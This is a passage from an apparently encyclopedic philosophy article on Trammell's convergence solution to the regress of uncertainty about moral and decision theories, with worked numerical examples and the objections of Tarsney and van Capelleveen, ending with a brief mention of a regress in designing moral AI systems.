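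Many moral theories don't look like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Kantian ethics, which classifies acts as satisfying or violating the Categorical Imperative but doesn't quantify how much worse murder is than lying. Commonsense morality ranks some wrongs as worse than others, but rarely quantifies the difference.

Absolute prohibitions are particularly difficult to accommodate, because Trammell's real-number scale cannot represent a value that takes priority over any amount of another. The entry describes a way to include them by capping the total value that good consequences can contribute and making the penalty for killing an innocent person larger than the cap. Then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, though a large enough benefit can justify a small risk of doing so. Anyone who thinks the prohibition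 should also cover small risks will reject this approach.

Trammell also requires that the moral theories make no claims about how to respond to uncertainty. Utilitarianism, for example, must be the view that an act is as good as its actual effect on total utility, not the view that people should maximize expected utility. This requirement is easy for utilitarians to meet, but harder for others. If a driver recklessly endangers someone who, by luck, comes to no harm, many deontologists would say that the driver wronged that person by imposing the risk. On their view, the act's moral value depends on the probability of harm that didn't occur, so they can't settle the moral question first and deal with risk afterwards.

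The separation also fails for anyone who thinks that morality means choosing as if one had an equal chance of being each person affected (the "veil of ignorance"). On that view, the true decision theory determines the true moral theory. Expected Choiceworthiness Theory leads to classical utilitarianism, a worst-case rule to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off, and Buchak's theory to a view in between.

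### Pooling doubts or taking them in stages

Most people are unsure about both the facts and morality. Trammell describes three ways to proceed. The first treats each combination of a state of the world and a moral theory as one possibility. The second works out a value under each moral theory and then combines those values. The third works out a value in each state and then combines those. The last two methods let one respond differently to moral and factual doubt, but they ignore any connection between one's beliefs about the two.

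The choice can change which act is best. Suppose an agent is certain that an act is worth its second-lowest possible value, and that a risky act has these values:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theory 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Moral theory 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Moral theory 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

If she pools all nine possibilities, the second-lowest value is 2, so a sure 3 is better. If she takes each moral theory first, she gets 4, 5 and 6, and the second-lowest of these is 5. If she takes each state first, she gets 6, 4 and 5, and the second-lowest is again 5. The risky act beats the sure 3 in either order.

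Trammell illustrates the problem with the same rule, which breaks the Dominance Principle (if there are only two possible values, it picks the higher one), but the problem can also arise under rules that meet his conditions. Suppose all nine possibilities are equally likely, and the agent uses the cautious rule that averages an act's expected value with its worst. The risky act is then worth 3 if she pools the possibilities or takes each moral theory first, but 3.25 if she takes each state first. A sure 3.1 is therefore better than the risky act on the first two methods and worse on the third. Expected Choiceworthiness Theory avoids the problem here, since the average is 5 on all three methods.

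The hierarchy could probably accommodate this doubt too. Trammell's order-1 theories take only a pooled list of values and probabilities, but one could widen the definition so that "cautious, pooled" and "cautious, states first" count as different theories. Each would give the act a definite order-1 value. From order 2 onwards there is only one list of values to combine, so the question of stages doesn't recur, and the first theorem's proof works from there.

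## Where convergence fails, and what critics propose instead

### A 1% credence that decides the choice

Trammell calls theories that respect the Dominance Principle "compromising" and theories that break it, such as the worst-case rule, "stubborn". He admits he can't fully rule out the stubborn ones and gives an example of what can happen to someone in that position.

An agent can take a sure 0.0001 or choose an act that is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. At every order, she has 99% credence in Expected Choiceworthiness Theory and 1% in the worst-case rule. At order 1, the act is worth 0.99 under the first theory and 0 under the second. At order 2, the expectation of those two values is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, while the worst case is still 0. Each further order multiplies the first value by 0.99, so at order k it is 0.99 to the power k, which falls below 0.0001 at order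 917. From that order on, both theories favour the sure 0.0001.

In the limit the act is worth 0, so a 99% chance of getting 1 is no better than getting nothing. The regress does settle on a value here, but a very implausible one. A smaller credence in the worst-case rule only delays the result. With a credence of one in a million, the act's value falls below 0.0001 after about 9.2 million orders.

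Excluding stubborn theories doesn't completely remove the problem. Consider cautious rules that put some weight on the worst case and the rest on the expected value. These rules all respect the Dominance Principle as long as the weight on the worst case is below 100%. If the agent has 1% credence in one of them and 99% in expectation, the same act ends up with these values:

| Weight on the worst case | Final value of the act |
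|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

So a theory with only 1% credence can meet every condition of the first theorem and still largely determine the result. This makes Harris's worry about extremists stronger than it appears under the rule with a 50% weight.

Trammell thinks that anyone who takes the worst-case rule seriously should, in fairness, also give some credence to the best-case rule. The act is then worth 0 under the worst-case rule and 1 under the best-case rule at every order, including the transfinite ones, so the range never shrinks. Falling back on expectation doesn't help. If each of the two rules has 1% credence, the act's value under expectation moves from 0.99 to 0.5 as the order increases, and it would approach 0.5 even if the act had only a 1% chance of success.

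Trammell has a partial reply. Even if stubborn theories are possible at most orders, the range still shrinks to a single value under conditions like those of his theorems, as long as orders with only compromising theories keep recurring however far up one goes. Each compromising order narrows the range, and the stubborn orders in between can't widen it. He suggests that the compromising orders might be ones like ω, which have no order immediately below them.

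This could settle a clash between the worst-case and best-case rules, but it wouldn't help the agent in the 917-order example, because the finite orders already push the act's value down to 0. Anyone who accepts the Analog Principle, under which a theory that is possible at one order is possible at all of them, also can't use this reply. Without that principle, the agent would still need a reason to take the worst-case rule seriously at some orders and dismiss it at others, and Trammell doesn't offer one.

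### Tarsney's objections

In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney treats Trammell's result as the most promising attempt to end the regress through convergence, but he doesn't think it solves the problem in general. He objects, among other things, that My Favourite Theory isn't compromising, because it adopts the most probable theory's values.

A single stubborn theory does not prevent convergence if its values never fall outside the range. Trammell points out that his proofs need only slight changes in this case. The theory can hold only one end of the range in place at a time, so the other end has to move.

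For example, suppose an act is worth 0 under a moral theory with 60% credence and 10 under one with 40%. At order 1, it is worth 4 by averaging and 0 by My Favourite Theory. Suppose also that the agent has 70% credence in averaging and 30% in My Favourite Theory at every order. At order 2, averaging gives 2.8. My Favourite Theory gives 4, because it follows the view with the most credence, which is averaging. At order 3 the values are 3.16 and 2.8, and at higher orders both converge to about 3.08. If we swap the two credences, My Favourite Theory has the most credence, so it follows its own previous value and gives 0 at every order. The value by averaging then falls towards 0.

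Tarsney's other examples do describe people the theorems don't cover. My Favourite Option doesn't seem to be cardinal, and many moral theories are incomplete or only rank acts. These gaps don't affect someone like the chooser in the coin toss, who knows what each outcome is worth and is unsure only about decision theories.

Tarsney also argues that an ideal reasoner could plausibly have some credence in infinitely many theories at each order, with no upper limit on the values they assign to an act. There would then be no highest value to bring down. If all the theories are compromising, this requires infinitely many possibilities at order 0, because compromising theories never assign values outside the range at the order below. But there could be infinitely many. For example, in an endless series of moral theories, the nth could have a credence of 1/2ⁿ and assign the act a value of 2ⁿ. Each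 theory would add 1 to the act's expected value, so the total would be infinite, and Trammell's real-number scale can't represent it.

Tarsney finds it compelling that people should be certain only of logical truths. This principle is the reason for expecting so many theories, and it may cause more trouble than their number does. An ideal reasoner who followed it would have some credence in both the worst-case and the best-case rule at every order, so the range would never shrink.

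Tarsney and Trammell also require slightly different kinds of convergence. Tarsney requires that, from some order onwards, all the theories someone finds possible permit the same options, while Trammell requires each act to have one value. Under the first theorem, the two requirements differ at finite orders only when acts are exactly tied, like the gamble and the sure 1/3. But Tarsney allows the order of agreement to be transfinite, and at order ω the only value left for that gamble is 1/3. So wherever the first theorem applies, Trammell can meet Tarsney's requirement too.

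### One principle that binds everyone

Tarsney concludes that, because of the regress, we must accept that some norm binds people regardless of what they believe, as externalists hold. His argument concerns ideal reasoners, who have unlimited time and computing power but no special insight into moral truth.

1. Someone may choose an option only if a true norm permits it and that norm applies to her.
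2. If externalism is false, a norm applies to an ideal reasoner only once she has dealt with her doubts about it. If she has any credence in a rival norm that forbids the option, she needs a higher-order norm that permits it.
3. At every order, a rational person has some credence in a norm that forbids the option.
4. So if externalism is false, an ideal and rational reasoner may never do anything.
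5. That is unacceptable, so externalism is true.

Convergence would refute step 3. In the coin toss, for instance, every theory the chooser finds possible favours tossing from order 4 onwards. Tarsney could reply that the chooser is wrong to be so certain that no other theory is true. He also has a weaker version of the step, which requires only that some people are uncertain at every order and that this shouldn't leave them with no permissible option. Trammell's theorems don't answer the weaker version, because some of those people will be unsure whether to rule out stubborn theories.

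As in his dissertation, Tarsney argues that only the enkratic principle, under which people should act in line with their beliefs about their reasons, binds everyone. Here he takes this to mean maximizing expected choiceworthiness, though he says a somewhat different rule would work equally well for his argument.

Tarsney calls this a second-order norm, whereas Trammell's similar Expected Choiceworthiness Theory is order 1. They differ only in how they number the orders. Tarsney reserves the first order for norms that respond to beliefs about non-moral facts, such as a rule to maximize expected welfare. Trammell puts choiceworthiness itself at order 0, so the first rule for handling uncertainty about it is order 1.

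Tarsney's reason for stopping at this point is that beliefs about what is rational are distinct from beliefs about what one has reason to do. Someone might wrongly believe that rationality requires her to follow My Favourite Theory without believing that this gives her any reason to act. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness therefore accounts for her moral doubts but not her doubts about the rule itself.

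He also argues for externalism without appealing to the regress. Suppose that a norm of rationality binds only those who think it probably does. Someone with 47% credence that she is required to do something could then infer that she is certainly not required to do it. That inference seems absurd, so norms must sometimes bind people who doubt them.

One could go further and accept Weatherson's view that only first-order norms exist. Tarsney argues against this with an example from Abelard Podgorski. A safe option is worth 0, and a risky one has two equally likely outcomes. Under moral theory A, the first outcome is worth 1 and the second −2. Under theory B, the first is worth −2 and the second 1. The risky option has an expected value of −0.5 under either theory, so if the true theory tells people to maximize expected value, Weatherson's view implies that the agent should choose the safe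 option. But suppose she knows that theory A is true if the first outcome will happen and that theory B is true if the second will. The risky option is then certain to be worth 1.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives the right answer here, provided she considers the facts and the moral theories together. If she first works out a value under each moral theory and then combines the results, as in one method Trammell describes, she gets −0.5 and wrongly plays safe.

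Tarsney's proposal does less well with the coin toss. The chooser has no moral doubts, but she is unsure whether expected utility theory or Buchak's theory is right. On his view, some rule for handling risk binds her, whatever her credence in the alternative. He doesn't take a firm position on which rule it is, so his proposal doesn't tell her whether to take the toss. If Trammell's conditions hold, by contrast, the toss is worth about 40.5 to her, so she should take it over the sure 40.

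### Certainty in the Dominance Principle

Trammell's solution also needs a stopping point. Someone who doubts the Dominance Principle can't pass that doubt up to a higher order, because doubting it means giving some credence to stubborn theories, which can prevent convergence or lead to absurd values. The Dominance Principle therefore plays a role like that of the enkratic principle in Tarsney's view. The Dominance Principle is less demanding in one respect, since it leaves open which decision theory is true. But the agent has to be certain of it, whereas the enkratic principle binds even people who reject it.

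Trammell allows that the Dominance Principle might in fact describe how subjective choiceworthiness always behaves, but he would face a problem if he said that it binds everyone too. For the agent with 1% credence in the worst-case rule, the principle requires her act to be worth more than 0 but less than 0.99 to the power k for every k, and no real number meets both conditions.

So Trammell would also have to claim that rationality forbids any credence in theories like the worst-case rule. Tarsney mentions a similar option for opponents of externalism, that rationality requires certainty about all truths of this kind, but doesn't find it promising. It would require people to be certain about a question on which the arguments leave many of them unsure.

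Trammell concedes that certainty about his assumptions may be rare or may never occur, and says he doesn't have it himself. He leaves readers to judge whether his results help us understand realistic cases.

How much this matters depends on which stubborn theories someone takes seriously. Trammell says he can't dismiss theories that give special treatment to tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. One such theory ignores every probability below some threshold, and it is stubborn because it can assign zero value to a tiny chance of a fortune. But from order 2 onwards, the relevant probabilities are the agent's credences in theories. If she is split between this theory and expectation, with both credences above the threshold, the two theories give the same average at order 2 and the disagreement ends. Trammell's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

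### A hierarchy in which nothing is permitted

Van Capelleveen's master's thesis, *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless* (2022), reaches a more negative conclusion about hierarchies like Trammell's. Van Capelleveen considers people whose evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities. They have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability assignments represents their beliefs. Philosophers have proposed several principles for choosing in this situation, and people can be unsure which is right.

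In van Capelleveen's main case, a decision-maker is unsure between two principles, one of which permits only option x and the other only option y. She is also unsure between two higher-order principles, which she can reuse at every order, and he stipulates that they always repeat the same two verdicts. To conclude that x, y or both are permissible, she would need a further principle, which she could also doubt. He infers that no option is permissible.

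Yet every principle she considers always permits at least one option, so she can be certain that at least one option is permissible. He argues that a theory of choice built entirely from those principles can't reasonably contradict something they all imply. Since he also rejects a single second-order principle that everyone should follow, he concludes that uncertainty about these principles shouldn't affect people's choices at all.

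The case doesn't meet Trammell's conditions, because its principles only sort options into permissible and impermissible, without giving them values, and its credences are imprecise. If we add values and exact credences and assume the conditions of the first theorem, the theories can favour different options at every finite order only if the two options are exactly tied, in which case the agent may choose either. The Dominance Principle is the further principle that van Capelleveen asks for, and the agent is assumed to be certain of it. If she isn't, his argument is much stronger.

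Imprecise credences can also leave a choice unsettled. Suppose the chooser in the coin toss can say only that her credence in Buchak's theory is between 20% and 40%. The final value of the toss is then anywhere from about 44 down to about 37, so it could be worth more or less than the sure 40. She needs a rule for choosing when values are imprecise, but van Capelleveen's decision-maker is unsure about exactly those rules.

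### Reasoners with limited time

Nobody can work through infinitely many orders one by one, but Trammell sets this problem aside to separate normative uncertainty from the limits of human reasoning. Tarsney also starts with ideal reasoners, but he argues that if externalism is true of them, it is true of everyone. Without externalism, people have to deal with their doubts about norms, and it would be odd if only those least able to do so had to. He also thinks limited reasoners are trying to approximate the choices they would make without their limits.

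Van Capelleveen thinks that reusing the same principles at every order is enough to make people uncertain at every order. This reuse can also make the answer easier to find. With two theories and fixed credences, a little algebra often gives the limit directly.

The 917-order example makes the ideal look doubtful. Someone who stops at order 10 would value the act at about 0.90 and choose it, while an ideal reasoner with the same credences would take the sure 0.0001. Most people would surely side with the person who stopped early. It seems more plausible that the credences are wrong than that the ideal is not worth approximating. Someone who gives the worst-case rule a 1% chance when thinking about ordinary gambles probably shouldn't automatically do the same at order 900.

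Setting limited reasoners aside also leaves part of Trammell's original question unanswered. He wanted to understand how he so regularly ends up knowing what to do despite being uncertain at every order. A theorem about ideal reasoners can show that his credences determine an answer, but not that he reached his own conclusions this way.

In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) considers how to design AI systems that make moral decisions. When people disagree about which decisions are right and which methods would produce them, designers should avoid arbitrary choices, but this leads to a regress like the one metanormativists face. Robinson argues that existing strategies for stopping the regress are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new one. Trammell's approach would probably be too difficult, since designers would need exact credences in a fixed list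 of theories and a common scale for their values.
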